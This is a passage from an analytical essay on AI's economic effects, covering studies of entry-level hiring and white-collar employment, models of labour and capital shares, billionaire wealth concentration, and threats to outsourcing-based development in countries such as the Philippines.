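The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, finds much less change across the whole American workforce. To measure how fast the occupational mix is changing, its researchers calculate the share of workers who would have to switch occupations to restore the mix of an earlier date. If a town went from 50 clerks and 50 nurses to 47 clerks and 53 nurses, that share would be 3%. They compare its rise since ChatGPT's release with its rise after the arrival of office computers and the internet.

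Their first report covered 33 months and found a stable labor market, as the researchers explained in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*. Their view was much the same by June 2026, when Kelly (2026) reported in *One chart shows AI's jobs impact* that AI was not causing major unemployment and that its effect resembled the early internet's. Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the mix of jobs has changed somewhat faster than after earlier technologies, but that the researchers found no connection between AI use and changes in employment or unemployment.

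Yale's results are compatible with Stanford's. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, so even a severe fall in their hiring would hardly move an index for the whole workforce. The comparison with the early internet is not entirely reassuring, because most travel agents and newspaper journalists still had their jobs in the late 1990s and many lost them later.

The best evidence on people who use AI at work comes from Denmark. For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, accounting and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workers who had adopted chatbots with those who had not, before and after ChatGPT's release. They found no significant effect on earnings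 or recorded hours in any occupation, and their estimates ruled out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time, and little of that gain led to higher pay.

Stanford's economists had to infer AI's influence from workers' occupations, whereas Humlum and Vestergaard knew who was using it. But their comparison would miss a fall in demand that hit users and non-users in an occupation equally, and it mostly covers people who already had jobs. Their surveys also ended in 2024, before AI agents could do much. The study is good evidence that early chatbots did not cut the pay or hours of Danish workers who used them, but poor evidence about new graduates or the AI of 2026.

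In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in July and August 2026, about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 9% said they had gained a promotion or other advancement because of it. The 3% is fewer than 40 people, and they may be wrong about why they lost their jobs. The question also leaves out people who were never hired, the group that Stanford's economists worry about.

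### The missing white-collar jobs

The hiring problem seems to extend well beyond the young. In November 2026, Axios reported in *1m+ missing jobs* that the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US had found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in the United States than the pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and they name AI as a possible cause.

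The 1.5 million figure compares employment with a trend line, so most of those jobs never existed. White-collar employment has fallen by less than half that number since April 2023, and the rest is growth that the trend predicted but that didn't happen. That growth might not have happened even without AI, since the trend dates from a long expansion with very low interest rates. A year earlier, Guy Berger, the institute's director of economic research, told S&P Global (2025) that he saw some evidence of AI affecting entry-level jobs, but thought it "unclear how much it matters" in total or relative to the business cycle.

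This shortfall is compatible with Yale's finding of a stable occupational mix. There were about 155 million American payroll jobs in April 2023. If a third of them were white-collar, an assumption made only for illustration, the changes since then would have reduced the white-collar share by about 1.2 percentage points. That drop matters a great deal to people looking for office work, but it is small for an economy in which people are always changing occupations.

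Hunter-Torricke could reasonably cite the 1.5 million to support his argument, because he worries most about middle-class professionals. But other sectors added six jobs for every white-collar job that disappeared, so work in general was not running out. These counts don't show whether the new jobs paid as well.

### The IMF's vacancy study

The IMF study *Bridging Skill Gaps for the Future* (Jaumotte, Kim and colleagues, January 2026) used millions of online job advertisements to track employers' demand for skills that were rare or unknown in the early 2010s. It then compared local labour markets in the United States, using census data on jobs and pay.

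They tracked employment in each area before and after employers began asking for AI skills, and compared it with areas where demand for those skills was lower or had not yet appeared. Total employment did not rise. In occupations with high exposure and low complementarity, such as clerical work, employment after five years was 6.3% lower for each additional percentage point of demand for AI skills. Demand rose by 0.57 points, which gives a predicted loss of 3.6%. Wages in these occupations dipped modestly after two to three years. They found no significant effect on highly exposed occupations with high complementarity.

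This pattern matches the complementarity index that IMF economists built in 2023 and gives some support to their view that AI threatens clerks' jobs more than judges'. But the data end in 2023, so any effect that took five years to appear must have started with AI skills that employers wanted by 2018, well before ChatGPT. The 3.6% therefore reflects an older generation of machine learning. Employment in jobs with low exposure was 4% to 5% lower after one year and after three, even though AI should barely have affected them. Jaumotte and colleagues suggest that losses in other occupations spilled over, but the areas may also have differed in some way that the method did not account for.

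The study's warning about the middle class comes from a separate analysis of all new skills. More than half of these skills were in information technology, and only some involved AI. Between 2013 and 2023, a one-point rise in the share of advertisements asking for a new skill raised local wages by 2.3% and employment by 1.3%. Managers and engineers gained most. Low-skilled workers also gained, probably because better-paid neighbours spent more on services, but workers in the middle did not benefit significantly. Jaumotte and colleagues write that this could contribute to a shrinking middle class. In Germany, where they had data only from 2019, new skills raised wages by 0.9% and had no significant effect on employment.

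In Jaumotte and colleagues' results, the middle class is falling behind both richer and poorer people, whereas Hunter-Torricke predicts that nearly everyone below the elite will lose. If AI followed the pattern of other new skills, cleaners and care workers would benefit from the spending of the rich. But when Jaumotte and colleagues looked at AI skills separately, they found no gain in total employment to offset the losses.

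### Young people looking for work in Britain

Hunter-Torricke sits on the UK Treasury's board, but British figures support his forecast less strongly than American figures do. *A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK* (2026), a joint study by the UK government and LinkedIn, found that hiring on the site was 14% lower in April 2026 than a year earlier and had fallen in every industry. On average, entry-level hiring had fallen at about the same rate as other hiring.

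Hiring fell by 14% overall, but entry-level hiring fell by 29% for accountants, 28% for graphic designers and 27% for software engineers. It rose by 25% for retail assistants and 17% for junior sales staff. The steepest falls were in jobs that produce or process information, where AI tools have improved most. Hunter-Torricke names law among the shrinking professions, but hiring of legal assistants fell by 14%, the same as hiring overall. Across legal work, senior hiring fell more than junior hiring.

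In engineering, entry-level hiring fell by 19% and senior hiring by 10%. The gap between the two appeared only in early 2026, which is late for an after-effect of the pandemic and roughly when firms began using coding agents widely. The UK government says the data are consistent with an effect from AI but are not causal evidence. Employers in these fields also have plenty of applicants, and LinkedIn's members are not a representative sample of British workers.

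The news sometimes reports larger falls, but much of the decline in those figures has nothing to do with AI. Figures from the jobs site Adzuna, reported in City AM's *AI disrupts UK hiring for tech and entry level roles*, show that UK postings for internships, apprenticeships and junior jobs that need no degree have dropped by nearly a third since late 2022. Many of these jobs are in shops, bars and warehouses. McKinsey's *Not yet productive, already disruptive* attributes the fall in such vacancies to weak consumer demand and rising employment costs. Adzuna's head of data science, quoted by Saunders (2025) in *Entry level jobs plunge*, said that higher National Insurance contributions (a payroll tax) and the Employment Rights Bill gave employers more reasons not to hire.

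### When companies blame AI

In an Open University survey of 1,500 British business leaders, 51% said AI had affected their hiring practices, according to The News International's *AI is quietly wiping out entry-level jobs, experts warn* (2026). That could mean recruiting fewer people or using software to sort applications. The article also describes a clearer case at Catalyst, a London advertising agency, where one junior employee using AI now handles five client accounts that used to need a small team.

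A company that has to cut costs may prefer to say it is becoming more efficient. *Stop ‘techwashing’ layoffs* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, criticised firms for presenting dismissals this way. In a survey reported in Briefly's *AI could be suppressing wages for young workers*, 59% of respondents said they would use AI to justify layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better". Lists of layoffs that companies attribute to AI are therefore poor evidence that AI is displacing workers.

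Firms may also stop hiring because of what they expect AI to do later. Tera Allas, a McKinsey adviser quoted by City AM, said that anticipated productivity gains were leading companies to pause some recruitment. This might help explain how hiring could fall soon after ChatGPT's release, when the tools were still weak. AI would then be a cause of the lost jobs, but the jobs could come back if the tools fell short of expectations. About a year ago, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months, but in this year's survey only 14% said it had (Rike and Buchanan, *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, 1 December 2026).

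Some employers have already changed course. IBM has announced plans to increase entry-level hiring substantially, and the accounting firm PwC has recommitted to entry-level hiring in about a fifth of its offices after cutting back the year before, according to Kellogg Insight's *AI is wiping out entry level jobs*. A firm that hires no juniors will eventually run short of experienced staff, unless AI can replace them too.

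### The next few years, and 2050

Entry-level hiring in office jobs exposed to AI will probably stay weak for the next year or two. The Stanford gap was still growing in June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, and AI has improved a great deal since most of the hiring decisions in the data were made. Companies also take time to reorganise around new tools, so most of the effects of today's agents don't show up in the statistics yet. This supports Hunter-Torricke's view that AI will affect jobs more than it has so far.

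If Hunter-Torricke is right about the scale of AI's effect on jobs, and AI is becoming a substitute for experienced workers as well as beginners, the employment gap should spread to older age groups, separations should rise in exposed jobs, and pay in those jobs should start to fall behind. The gap may have begun to spread. For workers aged 26 to 30, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap of about 7 points in one of their two samples, though in their main sample it was 5 points and not statistically significant. In their data, separations in exposed jobs have not risen much, and pay has not fallen far behind.

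These data cannot support a forecast for 2050. The Stanford gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. At that rate it would reach 100% in the mid-2040s, leaving no young people in exposed jobs, but neither that projection nor one in which the gap levels off next year is reliable. The records since ChatGPT's release cover less than four years, during which the technology changed drastically, and they contain nothing about occupations that do not exist yet or laws that governments have not passed. Today's 22-to-25-year-olds will be in their late forties by 2050, and the data cannot show whether those who missed a first job in 2026 will have found good work by then.

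## How replacing workers could concentrate income and wealth

Hunter-Torricke expects profits to "explode" and workers' share of output to shrink as AI displaces workers. But workers can still be better off with a smaller share if output grows enough. Most people's prospects would worsen only if machines became cheap and capable enough to lower what a person can earn.

The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest, which goes to owners. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, puts the capital share in developed countries at between 20% and 40% over the long run, which leaves 60% to 80% for labour. The split has moved that much without AI, so a fall of a few points in the labour share in the next few years would be weak evidence for Hunter-Torricke's forecast. A labour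 share far below anything on record would be much stronger evidence.

### A smaller share can mean higher pay

Economists often model the split between workers and owners with this formula for output:

Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and software) and L is labour. The number a sets the weight of capital in production, and r sets how easily capital can replace labour. Economists usually convert r into the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − r). In an example from *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht, 2026), wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 20% more equipment per worker, so their elasticity is about 2.

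Suppose that a is 0.4 and the economy has one unit each of capital and labour, so output is 1. If competition means that workers and owners each earn what their input adds to production, workers receive 0.6 and owners 0.4. Suppose capital then grows to nine units while the number of workers stays the same.

| | At the start | Nine times the capital, elasticity 2 | Nine times the capital, elasticity 0.5 |
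|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 3.24 | 1.55 |
| Labour share | 60% | 33% | 93% |
| Workers' income | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.44 |
| Owners' income | 0.40 | 2.16 | 0.11 |

At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5. The bracket is 0.4 × √9 + 0.6 × √1 = 1.8, and squaring it gives an output of 3.24. Labour accounts for 0.6 of the 1.8, so it receives a third of output, or 1.08. Wages have therefore risen by 80%, even though the labour share has almost halved. Owners' income has grown more than fivefold, so the gap between the two groups is much wider. Hunter-Torricke could fairly criticise such an economy, but its workers have not lost their prospects.

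At an elasticity of 0.5, there are soon too few people to use the extra machines. Wages rise by 141%, while the owners' income falls to about a quarter of what it was, even though they have nine times as much capital. Trammell and Patel compare the machines in this case to hammers, since a third hammer is not much use to someone with two hands.

The second case is closer to the economy of the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found quite consistently that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. Albrecht, who criticises Trammell and Patel, also puts most estimates of the elasticity well below 1. More machines of the old kind would therefore tend to raise the labour share, so Hunter-Torricke's forecast requires AI to push the elasticity above 1. All three writers find that plausible, but studies of past machines cannot confirm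 it.

Even then, adding capital never lowers wages in this formula. If machines and workers were perfectly interchangeable, wages would stay at 0.6 however many machines there were. Wages fall when technology lets machines take over more of the work, which the formula can represent as a rise in a. If a jumped from 0.4 to 0.7 with one unit each of capital and labour, output would still be 1, but wages would halve to 0.3. At an elasticity of 2, capital would have to grow almost sixfold to bring wages back to 0.6. If machines took over the same work gradually and investment grew fast enough, wages might never fall.

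### When a machine does an hour's work for $2

Suppose a bookkeeper earns $25 an hour and an AI system can do an hour of the same work equally well for $2. Employers then have little reason to pay a person more than about $2 for it, and competition between sellers of AI keeps the price close to that cost. The bookkeeper's skill loses 92% of its value, while her former employer produces more than before. Hunter-Torricke's forecast requires the same to happen to most of the other work people could do, because otherwise she could move to a job that machines do badly or expensively.

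*The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, is the best-known account of this escape route. In their model, production consists of many tasks. Automation moves some of them from people to machines, which lowers the labour share and can lower wages. It also makes production cheaper, which raises demand for the tasks people still do. Innovation creates new tasks in which people have an advantage at first. If new tasks appear as fast as machines take over old ones, the labour share can stay roughly constant for a very long time. Wages are most at risk from machines only slightly cheaper than the people they replace, because the savings are too small to create much demand elsewhere.

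The technology analyst Ben Thompson, replying to Trammell and Patel, argues that people create new kinds of valuable work after machines replace the old ones, citing the decline of farm work. Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises his reply.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, give a reason to doubt that this will continue. They break work down into much smaller pieces than a job description does. Teaching economics, for example, includes recalling theories, preparing slides and seeing from students' faces that they are lost. They argue that innovation only recombines such pieces. Writing prompts for AI is a new job, but it consists of defining a goal, drafting, reading and deciding whether to try again, all of which people did before. If AI can do all the pieces, it can also do any new job people assemble from them.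 This is a more careful version of Matt Shumer's remark, which Hunter-Torricke quotes, that AI is improving at whatever people might retrain for. The argument holds only if AI masters all the pieces, or nearly all.

### What happens to wages if AI can do everything

Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them. Adding up a spreadsheet takes very little, while walking on two legs over rough ground takes a lot. As computing improves, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking. The effect on wages depends on whether the ranking has a top. The human brain has finite computing power, which suggests that there is a top. If so, machines will eventually be able to do every task. If there are always enough harder tasks left for people, wages can rise forever.

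They simulated four cases. The growth rates come from Korinek's later summary in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024).

| Scenario | How far automation goes | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | A constant fraction of tasks in each period, but never all of them | They rise with output, which grows by about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18% a year |
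| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse sooner |
| Early burst | Many tasks soon, for example most cognitive ones, with a long tail of harder tasks left | They collapse, then recover and rise with output |

Wages can collapse even when some work still requires people. Suppose there are 100 interchangeable workers but only enough of that work for 30. The other 70 have to compete with machines and accept pay no higher than the cost of using a machine instead. Because they would also take the 30 safe jobs, pay falls there too. In the early-burst scenario, wages recover once investment has produced so many machines that workers are scarce again.

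That last scenario resembles what Hunter-Torricke expects for office workers in the next ten years, but it ends well. Someone whose whole career fell within the bad years might not think so.

Korinek and Suh also found several things that could change the outcome. Society could reserve some jobs for people even if machines could do them, such as those of priests and judges, and enough of these "nostalgic jobs" would keep labour scarce and wages growing. A shortage of something that nobody can manufacture, such as minerals, makes the outlook for wages worse. When workers differ in skill, a shrinking group of superstars can earn more and more while automation devalues the work of the majority. These superstars are the closest parallel in the paper to Hunter-Torricke's elite with AI-augmented abilities.

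However, their basic model does not show who ends up rich, because it has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital. When wages collapse in the baseline scenario, that household is richer than ever because it collects the income from the machines. A divided society appears only if some people own the machines and others don't.

Restrepo's later solo paper, *We Won't be Missed* (2025), takes complete automation further, and its conclusion is better for workers than it first sounds. (Restrepo has sat on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025.) In the paper, AI can do all valuable work, given enough computing power, or compute. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and live performance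 probably aren't. AI eventually takes over all the bottlenecks, but it may leave some supplementary work to people because compute is more useful elsewhere.

A worker can then earn no more than the cost of the compute that would replace her, which is the $2 rule applied to the whole economy. As compute grows without limit and the number of people does not, labour's share of income falls towards zero. According to Fortune (2026), the paper argues that most human work won't be automated, but Restrepo calls that only a possibility. Even if most work isn't automated, the same limit on pay applies to the jobs people keep.

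Yet he also shows that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI. If a representative slice of the workforce moved to a zone without AI and produced things as before, they could earn their old wages. In a competitive economy, people end up where they add most to output, so if these workers stay in the AI economy, they must be earning at least as much as a group. Wages could still fall to $2 an hour if machines made the things that workers buy cheaper by an even larger factor. But a bookkeeper would be in serious trouble if her pay fell long before her rent did.

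The argument depends on conditions that the real world may not meet. Markets have to be competitive, and compute and human skill have to be the only scarce inputs. But people in the zone without AI would also need land and energy, and demand from data centres and robot factories would raise the price of both. Restrepo replies that AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that the combined income from labour, land and other scarce resources would still rise. That helps workers who own land but not those who rent. Workers also use buildings and equipment today, which they would have to pay for in the same way. This helps explain why wages can collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's. His guarantee also covers workers only as a group, so some could lose heavily.

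How automation affects workers depends on what limits it. If compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, total wages keep rising, and people have time to move between tasks. If compute is plentiful and the limit is what AI can do, each advance replaces workers immediately. People whose last protected task is automated take a sudden pay cut, while those whose tasks are still safe temporarily earn large wage premiums. Companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, which suggests that compute is scarce, but AI has also improved in sudden jumps, so the transition will probably involve both gradual and sudden automation.

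Restrepo does not say when any of this would happen. By his figures, the world's computers can perform about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain performs at least 10^15. At 10^15 each, eight billion brains would have about 8,000 times the capacity of all those computers. The labour share would approach zero only once computers had far more capacity than people, or sooner if AI can do most paid work with much less computation than a brain uses. That may well be possible, because paid work does not require everything a brain does.

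### Why ownership matters more as wages matter less

Trammell and Patel focus on who owns the capital. Their essay revisits *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), in which the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think his argument did not hold in the past, when accumulating capital made workers scarcer relative to capital and raised their wages, but will hold once machines can operate without workers.

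The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and probably well over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the Gini for income would rise to about 0.75, the present figure for wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

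But people do not own the same mix of assets. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is in real estate, usually their own homes, and a modest house adds nothing to the production of chips or robots. The land under it is not worth much either, since the price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Shares in companies would gain much more from automation, and about 42% of Americans owned none in 2022. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest the income Gini might settle around 0.95, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return from then on.

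Wealth inequality could keep rising if richer investors earned higher returns and reinvested more of them. Suppose one investor has $1 million, earns 7% a year and reinvests all of it, while another has $100,000, earns 5% and spends half of those earnings. The first starts with 10 times as much as the second and has about 29 times as much after 25 years. Today, someone with little capital can narrow such a gap by earning a good salary. Without wages, the second investor would have to catch up by saving more or taking bigger risks.

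Albrecht accepts that AI could raise the capital share but doubts that it would reach 100%. He points out that this would require one of two extreme conditions. Either machines are perfect substitutes for people, with no task in which people keep an advantage, or capital accumulates forever without its return falling below what savers demand. He compares capital to a leaky bucket that investors have to keep refilling. Faster AI progress makes the leak bigger because equipment becomes obsolete sooner. If savers want 5% a year and a $100,000 robot loses 30% of its value each year, the robot has to earn $35,000 a year to be worth buying. Eventually an additional robot would earn less than that, and accumulation would stop.

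The capital share might then level off at 50%, 60% or 70%. Albrecht thinks the economy would spend a long time in this range even if the share were heading for 100%, so the range matters more than the endpoint for a forecast about 2050. In the worked example above, a capital share of 67% accompanied an 80% rise in wages. The same share could come with falling wages if automation advanced faster than investment, so Hunter-Torricke's prediction about shares could come true whether or not his prediction about prospects does.

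Albrecht's reply is weaker on inequality among owners. He measures inequality by the split of income between labour and capital, which he admits is a big assumption. If 60% of income went to capital, inequality would be very different in a country where everyone owned shares than in one where only a few families did.

Other critics questioned whether property would survive such a change. According to Slashdot, Thompson finds it contradictory to imagine that AI will dominate everything while property laws stay the same. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, complained that people on all sides of these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. Hunter-Torricke assumes that owners will keep their legal claims on the machines while everyone else loses the political power to tax them. He doesn't argue for this assumption, though it could prove true.

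### Narrower pay gaps, wider wealth gaps

Income inequality and wealth inequality could move in opposite directions. *AI Adoption and Inequality*, a 2025 IMF working paper by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli, combined household data with a task-based model of automation. It found that AI could reduce wage inequality by displacing high-income workers, whereas earlier waves of automation increased it.

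Two things work against this. AI also tends to assist people with the tasks high earners do, so some high earners will become more productive and earn more. High earners own more assets too, so they gain more when the return on capital rises. The effect on wealth is especially strong when firms can choose how much AI to adopt, because replacing a highly paid worker saves more than replacing a low-paid one.

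AI could narrow the gap in pay while widening the gap in wealth. A lawyer might earn $200,000 and own $1 million in shares, while a cleaner earns $30,000 and has no savings. If AI cuts the lawyer's pay to $150,000 and raises the value of her shares by half, her salary falls from nearly seven times the cleaner's to five times, but the gap in wealth grows by $500,000. The usual figures on wage inequality are therefore a poor test of Hunter-Torricke's forecast. The example also complicates his account of who loses, because many of the professionals he worries about own shares and would recover some of their losses as investors. Younger ones, who have had less time to save, would recover much less.

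Georgieva has argued that low-skilled workers could gain as well. *AI productivity gains are making the rich richer* (Bove, 2026) quotes her saying in Davos that people in AI-enhanced jobs earn more and spend more in local restaurants, so "demand for low-skilled jobs goes up". Studies in San Francisco found that each new technology job led to 4.4 other local jobs, for cooks, shop workers, teachers, dentists and others. Georgieva still expects the middle class to be squeezed, because jobs that AI doesn't enhance are starting to pay relatively less.

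The IMF's vacancy study supports her argument for new skills in general, but not for AI skills alone. Her argument also depends on AI's gains going to many well-paid employees. If a thousand engineers each get a raise, they will eat out more often. If the same money goes to one shareholder, who will reinvest most of it because the rich tend to save a larger share of their income, little will reach local cooks.

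At the same event, European Central Bank president Christine Lagarde said AI's benefits may go to those who already control capital, energy and data, because AI needs a lot of all three.

### The largest fortunes so far

*There are now a record 3,300 billionaires in the world* (Hong, 2026) reported on 4 December that the number of billionaires had grown by 13% in a year and that they held a record $19.7 trillion. AI accounts for nearly 40% of the fortunes of those the article calls "moonshot billionaires", and those betting on it are getting richer twice as fast. In September, *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) reported a different count, which put billionaires' total wealth at only $15.1 trillion. Many large fortunes consist of private companies and other assets that are rarely sold, so a gap of several trillion dollars between estimates is not very surprising.

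Gioino's figures also show wealth becoming more concentrated among billionaires themselves. Twenty-nine people hold more than a quarter of all billionaire wealth, up from 7% for the equivalent group in 2017. This fits Hunter-Torricke's claim that wealth is gathering at the top very quickly. But the comparison starts five years before ChatGPT appeared, so AI cannot explain all of the increase.

Hunter-Torricke has also said that 12 American billionaires own more wealth than half of humanity. Oxfam America (2026) compares the poorest half of the world with the 12 richest billionaires of any nationality. Americans hold most of the world's biggest fortunes, so the mistake makes little difference to his point. Ynetnews' *World's 12 richest now hold more wealth than half of humanity* gives the 12 billionaires' combined wealth as $2.635 trillion.

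The poorest half of humanity is about 4.1 billion people, so the comparison implies that they own, on average, not much more than $600 each. These figures measure wealth after subtracting debts, so they are good evidence of how unequal ownership is but can be misleading about how individuals live. Trammell and Patel note that about a quarter of Americans have zero or negative wealth, having borrowed against their future wages. A newly qualified doctor with large student loans can count among the world's poorest people by this measure, while a farmer in a poor country who owns a cow and owes nothing ranks above her.

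According to Oxfam America's *Billionaires 4,000 times more likely to hold political office than ordinary people*, billionaires' wealth grew by $2.5 trillion in 2025, almost as much as the poorest half owns in total. The charity says the growth of AI-related shares benefited very rich investors, though it also blames tax cuts and weak action against monopolies. Its sources include Forbes and the UBS Global Wealth Report, according to Daily Sabah's *Billionaires' wealth jumped over 80% since 2020, Oxfam says*. The 80% rise is adjusted for inflation and measured from March 2020, so it includes the stock market's recovery from the pandemic.

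Much of this wealth is held in shares, whose prices reflect the profits that investors expect. The fortunes of AI investors have therefore grown partly because others in the market share Hunter-Torricke's belief that profits will explode. If that belief is wrong, those fortunes could shrink quickly.

### Who owns AI, and who gets the gains

The biggest gains from a new company usually go to its founders, early employees and first investors, because it grows fastest while it is still private. The share of American corporate capital in private firms rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%, according to Trammell and Patel. They expect it to rise further, because firms' value increasingly lies in technology that outsiders find hard to assess and that firms prefer not to disclose. Ordinary savers have some indirect access, since anyone with shares in Microsoft, including through a pension fund, owns a small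 part of OpenAI. A stock market listing lets anyone who can afford a share buy one, but usually after the biggest gains have been made.

Owning companies that make or use AI is worth a great deal only if they can charge much more than their costs. Suppose an accounting firm charges $100 for a tax return and AI cuts its costs from $90 to $30, raising its profit from $10 to $70. Its rivals then adopt similar software and undercut one another. After a few years the price may be $40, which returns the profit to $10 and gives customers the whole $60 saving. Profits stay high only if something keeps rivals out, such as a patent, exclusive data or customers who find it too much trouble to switch.

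Open-weight models could keep AI prices down. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. If a free model does a job nearly as well as the best commercial one, the commercial seller can't charge much extra for that job. It may still charge a lot for the hardest work, where a small advantage is valuable.

The economist and former Greek finance minister Yanis Varoufakis (2026) argues that any start-up like China's DeepSeek can wipe out the profits from selling AI overnight, and that the big technology companies, aware of this danger, prefer what he calls cloud rents. These are payments a company can collect because other people depend on its platform. A firm that gives away its AI model could still profit from the app store, advertising system or cloud service around it. Varoufakis predicts that companies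 that keep trying to sell AI as a product will have to change or perish. That seems too strong, since software companies have often made money in markets with free alternatives, but he is right that a free model does not guarantee a competitive market.

Susan Athey of Stanford and Fiona Scott Morton of Yale, a former chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, are economists who study competition and have similar worries. They argue that AI's benefits to consumers are "far from inevitable", according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases "The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2"* (2025).

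Even free models need chips and electricity to run. Korinek and Suh expect that owners of computing power could earn very high returns while it is scarce. Once enough has been built, which might take a long time, it should earn no more than other capital.

Users already seem to be benefiting a good deal from AI. In *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution*, an IMF working paper based on usage data from January 2025 to February 2026, Fan and Nguyen (2026) value the time AI saves at about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. Their figure is an estimate of the time's value, not money anyone has received. A freelancer who finishes early can take on another client or go home, but an employee may be given more work. In the Danish study of chatbot users, very little of the time saved turned into higher pay.

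If competition from open-weight models cuts the cost of an hour of the bookkeeper's work from $2 to 20 cents, AI companies earn less and clients pay less, but the most a person can charge for the same work also falls to 20 cents. Hunter-Torricke expects profits to soar while workers are ruined. In a fiercely competitive market, workers could be ruined even if profits didn't soar, and most of the gain would go to customers through lower prices. Whether the bookkeeper came out ahead would depend on how much of her spending went on things AI had made cheaper, and on whether she had any other income.

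## Whether poorer countries would fall further behind

When AI makes a service cheaper, the customers who save money and the workers who lose their jobs may live in different countries. If a bank in New York replaces call-centre staff in Manila with software from California, the savings and profits stay in the United States. Hunter-Torricke expects losses like this to bring economic collapse to the Global South and leave it at the mercy of whoever owns the computing power, which he calls "techno-colonialism". AI will probably widen the gap between rich and poor countries, but there is much less evidence that it will make poor countries poorer than they are now.

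Suppose the average income is $80,000 in a rich country and $4,000 in a poor one. If income grows by 3% a year in the rich country and 2% in the poor one from 2026, the averages will be about $163,000 and $6,400 in 2050. The rich country will then be 25 times as rich instead of 20 times, but people in the poor country will be 60% better off. If the poor country's income shrinks by 1% a year instead, it will fall to about $3,100, which could fairly be called a "collapse". Even the first outcome could be a bitter disappointment, because several East Asian countries grew by 6% or more a year for decades, and at 6% the poor country would have reached about $16,000.

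### The two usual routes out of poverty

Most countries that have caught up since the 1950s did so by exporting manufactured goods. Low wages attract factories, which hire people from farms where they produced little. Firms learn to make better products, wages rise, and the simplest work moves to a poorer country. Clothing manufacture moved this way from Japan to South Korea and Taiwan, then to China, and later to Bangladesh and Vietnam.

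Automation can remove a manufacturer's reason to build a factory in a poorer country. If a jacket takes two hours of labour, a factory that pays $1.50 an hour spends $27 less on wages per jacket than one that pays $15, which more than covers the shipping. If machines cut the labour to six minutes in both places, the difference is only $1.35. The manufacturer may then prefer to be near customers, engineers and a reliable electricity supply.

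Exported services opened a second route. A country with English-speaking graduates could sell call-centre work, bookkeeping and software to foreign firms without first building ports and factories. In *The Next Great Divergence*, a presentation of a UN Development Programme (UNDP) report, Schellekens (2025) warns that AI threatens both routes because call-centre work and manufacturing are highly exposed.

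The Philippines has a lot to lose from AI. Its outsourcing firms employed about 1.82 million people in 2024 and earned $38 billion, or about $21,000 per worker, according to the industry's association. If an AI company handled one worker's calls for, say, $4,000 a year, the foreign client would save $17,000, and the Philippines would lose the $21,000 that had paid for wages, office rents and local taxes. Some of the money might return if the client spent its savings on other Philippine services, but nothing guarantees that.

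That $38 billion was equal to about 8% of the country's GDP. If the industry disappeared evenly over ten years, the direct loss would reduce growth by at most about 0.8 percentage points a year, in an economy that grew by 5.7% in 2024. Call-centre workers would also spend less in local shops, and the peso would probably fall because fewer dollars would come in, making imports more expensive. If the industry disappeared in two years, the country would probably have a deep recession. But more than 95% of employed Filipinos work in other industries. In a country with hardly any outsourcing, such as Niger, AI would remove the chance to build an outsourcing industry.

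Early AI tools helped these workers. In *Generative AI at Work* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support staff, most of them in the Philippines, whose employer had introduced software that suggested replies. Staff using the software resolved 14% more problems per hour, and the least experienced resolved 34% more. If the number of calls stayed the same, a 14% gain would let the employer cut working hours by about 12%, yet the Philippine industry added more than 100,000 jobs in 2024. That is only mildly reassuring about the next decade, because the software in the study needed a person to talk to the customer, and newer systems often don't.

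### Chinese cars

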